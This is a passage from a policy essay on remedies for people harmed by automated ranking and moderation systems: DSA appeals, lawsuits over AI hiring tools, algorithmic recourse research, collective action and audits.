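Article 20 sets no fixed number of days for a platform to answer an appeal. Out-of-court bodies normally have 90 days, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 on average. That may be soon enough for someone who wants an account back, but it is too late for a post in a feed. Feeds favor recent posts, and X's drops them after 48 hours. If an author wins after 65 days, the post is eligible for recommendation again, but hardly anyone will see it. A remedy that matched the loss would give the post new exposure, for example by having the ranker treat it as new.

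Platforms often ignore the decision on an appeal. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling content the way User Rights had recommended in close to 90% of cases, and Meta in around 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok, 53% involving LinkedIn and below 7% involving Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

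The same institution can therefore work well or badly depending on the company. When TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe found that the post did not degrade anyone, and TikTok told the centre that it had carried out the decision. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of a blurred nude, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But Meta is the largest source of disputes, so its low rate affects the most people.

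On October 24, 2025, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that users apparently could not say why they disagreed or attach evidence. For example, a surgeon could object to the removal of her photograph but could not explain that it showed an operation.

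On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

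The commitments could give a reviewer more information, but they don't specify who the reviewer will be. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, which has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of the work it will automate, and wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found Meta compliant. It can open new proceedings but has none under way on Meta's moderation and complaints. It is still investigating how visible Meta makes political content, which is closer to ranking.

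### Why the same mistake comes back

An appeal can correct one person's case without fixing the cause. Suppose a platform hides gore using a classifier whose labeling rule is to hide any photograph that shows an open wound. Doctors post 10,000 photographs of operations a month, and the classifier hides 2,000 of them, although the platform's policy allows medical images. Doctors appeal one in ten of these decisions, and reviewers restore 90% of the photographs they look at, so appeals restore 180 photographs a month and leave 1,820 hidden.

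The next month the rule is the same, so the classifier hides another 2,000. A surgeon who posts ten photographs a month can expect to have two of them hidden every month, even if she wins every appeal.

The platform can improve on this either by making appeals easier, so that twice as many authors use them, or by changing the rule and retraining the classifier. We assume the retraining happens after three months and cuts errors to 500 a month.

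| Over one year | Wrongly hidden | Restored on appeal | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24,000 | 2,160 | 21,840 |
| Twice as many authors appeal | 24,000 | 4,320 | 19,680 |
| The platform changes the rule after three months | 10,500 | 945 | 9,555 |

Changing the rule more than halves the number of photographs left hidden and helps authors who never appeal. But it produces the fewest reversals, because there are fewer mistakes to reverse. A regulator who judged platforms by the number of successful appeals would rank the best outcome last. The reversal rate would not help either, since it is 90% in every row.

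Appeals are still useful because they supply the evidence for the change. In the first three months, reviewers would have confirmed that the classifier got 540 photographs of operations wrong, enough to show an engineer the pattern. The engineer would also have to check how much real gore the new rule lets through. The photographs would come only from authors who appealed, so a mistake that affects people who rarely complain could go unnoticed.

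The appeals process does not oblige a platform to take this step. Articles 20 and 21 concern particular decisions, and Appeals Centre Europe rules on individual disputes without making general observations on policy. Patterns are still visible in its cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the disputes it reviewed from digiQ, a Slovak association that reports hate speech. Most of these posts were in Slovak, and either the platforms' automated filters had missed them or the platforms had not assessed them at all. A weakness in one language suggests a problem with the classifier or its training data, which removing posts one at a time would not fix. Appeals Centre Europe sent examples from digiQ and two other groups to the Commission for its report on systemic risks, where they might lead to a demand for changes to the system.

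Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use such decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems and retrain their moderators, but they give no example of a platform that has done so. They also note that some platforms find it hard to track a moderation decision from beginning to end, which would make it difficult to tell which component to fix.

After winning an appeal, an outsider can wait a few weeks, post a similar item and see whether the platform hides it again. One such test proves little, but if ten doctors each tried it with several photographs, the results would show whether their successful appeals had changed the classifier. Platforms could publish a better figure by randomly sampling newly hidden items each month and reporting how many their reviewers would restore.

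Some researchers want challenges to happen earlier. Marco Almada's "contestability by design", as Lyons and colleagues describe it, would involve representatives of the people affected while engineers are still building the system, to detect problems and reduce the need for appeals. Surgeons consulted then might have objected to the rule about open wounds before it hid anything. This depends on someone predicting who will be affected, so it can't replace an appeals procedure for people nobody thought of.

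### Two lawsuits over hiring software

A rejected job applicant usually gets an automatic email or hears nothing, and doesn't know whether software ranked her. Most large US employers use AI in hiring, but there has been little litigation over it. Experts quoted in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) say this could be because such cases are complex and many applicants don't know that employers use the software. Two suits in federal court in California are testing what the law can do for rejected applicants.

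In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruiting software that more than 11,500 organizations use. The plaintiffs allege that its tools discriminate against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. One of these is that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

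In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. To belong, they must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse broader classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the filings, reports Workday's argument that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the features were ever used. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

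Whatever its merits, this argument shows how a lack of notice can undermine a case years later. Nobody told the applicants at the time that software was scoring them, so they could not have kept evidence of it. If employers and vendors recorded every scoring run, and applicants could request their own records, both sides could settle whether software had scored an applicant.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak without the rates for similar applicants at both kinds of employer, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing whether or not software ranks them. It does suggest that a rejection alone is poor evidence that software caused it.

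In the other suit, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, filed in January 2026, applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, whose software large employers use to assess candidates. The complaint alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants without their knowledge and scores them from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so they do not have to prove discrimination.

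That Act already contains much of what an appeal needs. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must send her a notice and a copy. It must then wait a reasonable time before rejecting her, and send a second notice if it does, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. She can dispute errors, and the agency that compiled the report generally has 30 days to investigate. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it only makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of the first half of the year, describes the theory as still being tested in the case.

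| | If the Workday plaintiffs win | If the Eightfold plaintiffs win |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No general duty to tell applicants | Notice and a copy of the report before a rejection |
| Standing | Applicants in the groups that the court accepts | Applicants whom Eightfold scored for an employer |
| Authority | The court | Eightfold for the report, the employer for the job |
| Deadline | Years after the rejection | Usually 30 days for a dispute |
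| Remedy | Money, and perhaps an order to change the software | Money, and correction of the applicant's report |
| Correction | Could reach the way the software ranks people | Reaches errors in one person's data |

If a CV reader recorded an applicant's six years of experience as one, she would do better with the rights that the Eightfold plaintiffs want. She could see the mistake while the job was still open and have it corrected, though the next applicant would have to catch the same error for herself. An applicant whom the software marked down for a real gap between jobs would have no inaccuracy to dispute. She would need a ruling like the one the Workday plaintiffs want, against the way the software treats such gaps.

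Neither would do much for people who never get as far as being rejected. One of the disputed Workday features, Fetch, searches past applicants and suggests some to recruiters for new jobs. Someone Fetch passes over has not applied for the new job, so the employer has no application to reject and no reason to write to her.

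## Choosing which form of recourse to require, and counting its costs

An appeal suits someone who can point to an error in a decision. Many people low in a ranking can't, because the software read their details correctly, applied its formula and put others ahead of them. For these people, computer scientists developed algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what they could change about themselves.

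### The cheapest change that reverses a result

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model. Their main example is credit. Let $x$ be the applicant's data and $f$ the model, which outputs +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An action $a$ is a change to the data, and the best advice is the solution to

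$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+a) = +1$$

The set $A(x)$ contains only changes that this person could make. She can pay off a debt or earn a PhD, but she can't get younger or lose a PhD she already has. The cost measures how hard a change is, for instance by how many other people she would have to overtake on the feature she is changing.

In one hypothetical example, a refused applicant could win approval by cutting her credit cards from five to three, reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. US lenders must already tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal, but a reason such as a short credit history may not suggest anything useful to do.

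The same calculation can prove that nothing she could do would help. For example, a simple published formula may reject everyone over a certain age. Ustun and colleagues therefore say that transparency and explainability do not meaningfully protect recourse. They also show that if people can change all the data a linear model uses, everyone has a route to acceptance, unless the model gives everybody the same answer. That route may be unrealistic, such as raising one's income from $50,000 to $1 million. Before buying hiring software, an employer could run this check on a sample of past applicants and count how many have no realistic route.

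### Recourse and the ability to plan

*The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) argues that rejected people are owed a way to reverse the decision, because people who can't expect to reverse refusals have little reason to make long-term plans. It gives the example of someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. If software refuses the loan, the rest of the plan fails too.

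Recourse can be understood as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good, one that would keep delivering its benefit if circumstances changed. A friend, for example, helps you now and would also help you if things went badly. Recourse is similarly valuable even to people who never use it, because they know they could put things right, and this gives them grounds to trust the institutions that judge them.

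By this standard, advice must work reliably. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who learns the grade average she needs to enter a computer science course and spends a year retaking classes to reach it, but by then the cut-off has risen. They propose that advice should bind the institution until a stated expiry date, even if the rules become stricter for everyone else. They also want each notice to say whom to contact if the applicant thinks she already meets the conditions, since her record may contain an error.

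### Ten interviews and thirty qualified people

Suppose an employer has ten interview places. The ten best applicants score from 80 to 89, one at each mark, so the cut-off is 80. Another 20 applicants score from 75 to 79, four at each mark. The software advises each of these 20 how to gain five points, and all of them do.

| Score | Applicants before the advice | Applicants afterward |
|---|---|---|
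| 85 to 89 | 5 | 5 |
| 84 | 1 | 5 |
| 80 to 83 | 4 | 20 |
| 75 to 79 | 20 | 0 |
| Cut-off for ten places | 80 | 84 |

All 30 now score at least 80, but 20 of them don't get an interview. Only four of the 20 who followed the advice get one, and they take the places of four people who had done nothing wrong. Different starting scores would change who gets an interview, but at least 20 people would always be left out. If the employer had promised to honor its advice, it would have to interview 30 people instead of ten.

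The effort may still be worthwhile if the extra points reflect real skills, because the employer meets better candidates and applicants who aren't selected can use their new qualifications elsewhere. But the 16 who improved and still weren't selected could not rely on the advice. A driving test doesn't have this problem, because one person's pass doesn't raise the standard for the next.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds. They began with 100 artificial applicants for ten places. In each round the winners left, between eight and 12 new applicants arrived, and the losers received advice. The researchers then measured reliability:

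$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{people who reached the old cut-off and got a place}}{\text{people who reached the old cut-off}}$$

Reliability counts only people who had acted on advice, so in the interview example it is 4/20, or 20%. In the simulations where people followed the advice exactly, reliability fell close to zero once at least half of them acted and about nine or more newcomers arrived per round. When there were few newcomers, the cut-off could fall, so the advice still worked but people had done more than they needed to. The simulated applicants had only two random characteristics each, so the figures don't predict any real market. Employers could, however, measure the same ratio from their own records and publish it alongside the advice.

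One fix is to aim higher than the old cut-off. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, built a method that predicts how far the cut-off will rise, sets targets accordingly, and decides whom to advise. Aiming at the old cut-off took effort and hardly improved people's chances. Higher targets worked better but cost more, with cost measured as the distance a person's data moves, which has no everyday unit. On California income data, letting people make changes up to six times as large raised the share of rejected people who got in from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average cost rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about as much at a cost of 0.61.

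These gains displace other people. If an institution accepts 40% of applicants, at most two-thirds of the rejected 60% can get in, and only if everyone accepted earlier loses their place. If 51.4% of the rejected applicants got in, about three-quarters of the places would go to different people. Jabbari's model assumes that people accepted the first time make no effort to keep their places.

Advice works better for those who follow it when others don't. In a test on German credit data, when only half the people acted on their advice, they achieved two-thirds of the success seen when everyone acted, at half the total cost, because they faced fewer rivals. So an institution that chooses whom to advise also partly chooses who succeeds. In another test, Jabbari's method, whose objective did not include equal treatment, advised about 84% of the rejected men who could realistically have reached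 the old cut-off, but only 67% of the women. It raised men's chances by about 23 percentage points and women's by about 11.

In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) imagine a planner who matches many applicants to many lenders, taking account of the effort each match would require and the number of places. If there are fewer places than applicants, no matching avoids a loss. If there are enough places, the planner can eliminate the loss by moving them to the lenders that applicants could most easily satisfy. This suggests that a rejected applicant may gain more from a referral to an employer with vacancies than from better advice. But most job markets have no such planner, and one would need a great deal of personal data.

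### Who gets the offer

Operators also have their own reasons for offering a second chance. When Apple refuses a credit card application, it sometimes invites the applicant to join a program called Path to Apple Card. One applicant's steps included cutting card debt from more than $4,000 to under $670 in four months. By January 2024, more than 200,000 people had completed the program and got the card.

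*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) models a lender that can accept applicants, reject them or set a requirement they must meet to be accepted. Unless the requirement is strong enough to make bad risks profitable or to drive them all away, the lender does best by rejecting low scores, accepting high ones and setting the requirement for those in between. This middle range extends to both sides of the old cut-off, so a lender that used to accept everyone above 80 might now impose conditions on everyone from 70 to 90. An applicant scoring 72 would gain a chance at a loan, but one scoring 85 would have to spend months meeting a requirement when she would previously have been accepted at once. A regulator that requires lenders to offer recourse should therefore check whether outright acceptances fall.

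### When the same advice helps people cheat

An applicant who learns that a forklift license counts can earn one or falsely claim to have one. *Transparency Through the Lens of Recourse and Manipulation*, a workshop paper, examines this dilemma, and *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) develops it in detail.

In one model, a bank gains one point for each loan to someone who repays and loses one for each loan to someone who defaults. A rejected applicant can follow the bank's advice, which makes her more likely to repay, or copy the details of an approved applicant from an online forum, which doesn't. She takes the easier option, or does nothing if the loan isn't worth the effort of either. The bank can't detect lies. Its advice describes profiles that only just qualify, so people who share the advice give others the easiest profiles to copy.

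Chen and colleagues ran the model on data about law students, incomes and credit, with randomly set costs for improving and for lying. As the bank advised more people, a smaller share improved honestly and a larger share lied. A bank that cares only about profit would therefore often advise very few people. According to the workshop paper, the resulting losses can also fall disproportionately on groups defined by race or gender.

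Chen and colleagues suggest that a government or charity could pay part of the cost of improving. When the subsidy covered nearly the whole cost, nearly everyone improved honestly. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because only people whose costs were already low could use them. Checking applicants' claims would also help, because an employer that asks to see a forklift license has much less to fear from saying that the license counts.

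What should count as cheating is also debatable. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention a résumé tool that favored applicants named Jared, and compare strategic name changes with a Black job-seeker who changes names to get a CV taken seriously. Both exploit a criterion that has nothing to do with the job, and criteria that are easy to fake are often poor ones. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think such manipulation may be justified when the system is blatantly unfair, and they recommend regular audits of the gap between what a system measures and what ought to matter.

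Operators commonly cite gaming as a reason for secrecy, as X did for the prompts in its spam detector. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides the best evidence on the drawbacks of disclosure. It reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app built to imitate lenders who score people by their phone use. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Others earned rewards for appearing intelligent.

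When the researchers revealed how the app made its guesses, the performance of ordinary models fell by 23% on average. They then trained a model that allowed for how easily people could fake each behavior. It is easier, for example, to send more text messages than to receive more calls. Disclosure reduced that model's performance by only about 8%. A spammer with thousands of accounts has more at stake than the people in this experiment, so these figures may understate the loss for a feed. But the experiment shows that an operator can measure gaming and reduce it by changing the model instead of hiding it.

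Secrecy can also hurt the operator, because people who can't see a rule still try to guess it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting difference in prediction error the "price of opacity". They identify a condition under which this difference is positive, making openness the better policy. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who respond to past rules, as students do when they look up last year's admission cut-off. In some settings the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give each rule relative to the one that replaced it. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about ten. This is a theoretical bound and doesn't predict how many mistakes a real operator would make.

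The evidence supports only limited secrecy. Spammers can easily test thousands of posts, so X has some reason to hide its spam filter's exact prompts. An employer has much less reason to hide a criterion it can verify. The risk of gaming does not justify refusing to show an applicant the data the system holds about her. If an operator says disclosure would ruin its system, a regulator can ask for an experiment like the one in Kenya.

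### Remedies that favor people with time

Someone who works two jobs and shares a phone is less likely to follow advice, file an appeal or experiment with feed settings than someone with free time and a lawyer in the family. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise this objection to their own proposal. Disadvantaged people may need recourse most often but have the least time, energy and money to pursue it, and others may blame them alone if they don't.

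They reply first that society can offer recourse and reduce hardship at the same time, and second that privileged people already have recourse. A rich person pays a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and a powerful one gets his son into university through a sham athletic scholarship. A formal procedure would distribute recourse more fairly.

The second reply is persuasive only if less privileged people can also use the procedure. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore suggest that relatives or appointed representatives should be able to act for someone. A hospital patient on morphine, for instance, can't argue with an insurer. They also want a limit on how burdensome advice can be. Above it, the notice would state that the route is probably too burdensome to pursue, and officials could count such notices. A high count would show that the institution needs reform and that more advice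 would be pointless.

Neither reply deals with harms that are small for each person. If a marketplace puts its more expensive products first and 20 million shoppers each lose $2 a year, the total loss is $40 million, but few of them will spend half an hour complaining about $2. If 1,000 shoppers complained and won refunds, the marketplace would pay $2,000 and keep its ranking. When an image search for "CEO" shows mostly white men, no individual has a refund to claim. In both cases, someone has to act for the whole group or change the system directly.

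### Acting together

Pooling complaints reveals patterns, but it doesn't force anyone to respond to them. When civil society groups submitted disputes to Appeals Centre Europe in bulk, platforms carried out only a handful of the decisions, as far as the centre knows.

Users can put pressure on a company directly. In July 2022 Instagram was testing a full-screen feed and showing more posts from accounts people did not follow. A petition asked it to go back to showing friends' photos, and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian shared the message with their hundreds of millions of followers. Within days, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company would end the test and temporarily reduce recommendations. In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said AI recommended more than half of what people saw on Instagram. The protest won a quick concession that did not last, and it relied on celebrities whom sellers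 and job applicants could hardly recruit.

A representative with the right to sue can win a more durable remedy. The Digital Services Act lets users authorize nonprofit organizations to exercise some of their rights for them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to preserve it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. No user had to prove a personal loss. The order covered every Dutch user, but it helps only those who choose the non-profiled feed.

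Regulators can order changes to the ranking itself. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service at the top of search results and demoting its rivals. The highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page. The Commission ordered Google to treat rival services the same as its own but let it decide how, and Google complied by letting rivals bid for places in its shopping box. Foundem, a British price-comparison site that had complained to the Commission in 2009, closed in 2016, a year before the decision. In March 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view, under a newer law, that Google Search still favored Google's own services. A regulator can change the results for everybody, but the process may take eight years, and the operator may comply in a way that leaves much of its advantage in place.

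### Audits with and without consequences

A regulator that orders a design change needs a way to check it. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case alleging that Meta's system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race and sex, among other things. Meta agreed to build software that would make the people who saw a housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the two audiences had to match within 10% for 91.7% of the covered ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer checked the figures, and a court supervised the agreement until June 2026, so a poor result could bring Meta back before a judge.

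In 2025 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested the software with real ads. It reduced the differences between audiences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement measured total views of an ad rather than the number of different people who saw it, and it allowed Meta to reduce the difference by showing the ad less to everyone. The audit had consequences, but it checked a target that only partly matched what house-hunters needed.

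Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, but they don't have to stop using a tool that does badly. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from 18. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to their tools, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency had received two complaints in two years, which is not surprising since few applicants know that software has ranked them.

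The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act fall in between. A platform that gets an unfavorable report must say within a month how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The Commission can then investigate and impose fines, but neither is automatic.

Systems also change between audits. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a running document that records what a system optimizes for, why its designers chose that goal, and what each update changed. For a feed, the document would give the reason for each change to a scoring weight, so an auditor could check whether the change had the effect its designers predicted. The paper includes sample reports but no evidence that such reports change how companies behave, and a company could document a harmful choice thoroughly without correcting it.

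### Matching the remedy to the problem

The remedies burden different people. Algorithmic recourse burdens the person who follows the advice and, when places are limited, those she displaces. Appeals take the complainant's time and require the operator to pay reviewers. Orders to change a system cost the operator and the public money, and may raise prices or make results less relevant for others.

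Individual remedies make most sense when one person has lost a lot and can identify the mistake. When small losses are spread over many people, or a pipeline drops items without any decision about them, a legislature should give a representative or regulator the power to act, and attach consequences to the audits. Many problems need both kinds of remedy, since changing the rule for future applicants doesn't give the job to someone who has already been wrongly rejected.

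| Problem | Stage | Recourse that can reach it | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CV reader records six years' experience as one | Data that feeds the ranker | A copy of the record and a right to correct it | Notices, storage and staff | The next applicant meets the same error |
| A filter hides one post by mistake | Late-stage filter | An individual appeal | Reviewers' time and the author's | The post returns when nobody is looking |
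| A filter keeps hiding surgeons' photographs | Late-stage filter | Group complaints backed by an order to change the rule | Retraining, and some real gore getting through | The operator restores the listed photographs and keeps the rule |
| Search keeps missing goods described in unusual words | Retrieval | An order to change retrieval, followed by an independent audit | New indexes and slower searches | The audit tests only the changes the operator proposed |
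| An applicant falls just below the cut-off for ten places | Ranker | Advice with honest odds, or more places | The applicant's effort, or extra interviews | Others improve too and the cut-off rises |
| A formula costs millions of shoppers a little each | Ranker | A regulator or a representative's lawsuit | Years of legal work | The operator meets the target without helping the people it was meant to protect |
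| A reader dislikes her feed | Ranker, and sometimes retrieval | A control that works and keeps its setting | The reader's time | Few people find it, and the default stays the same |
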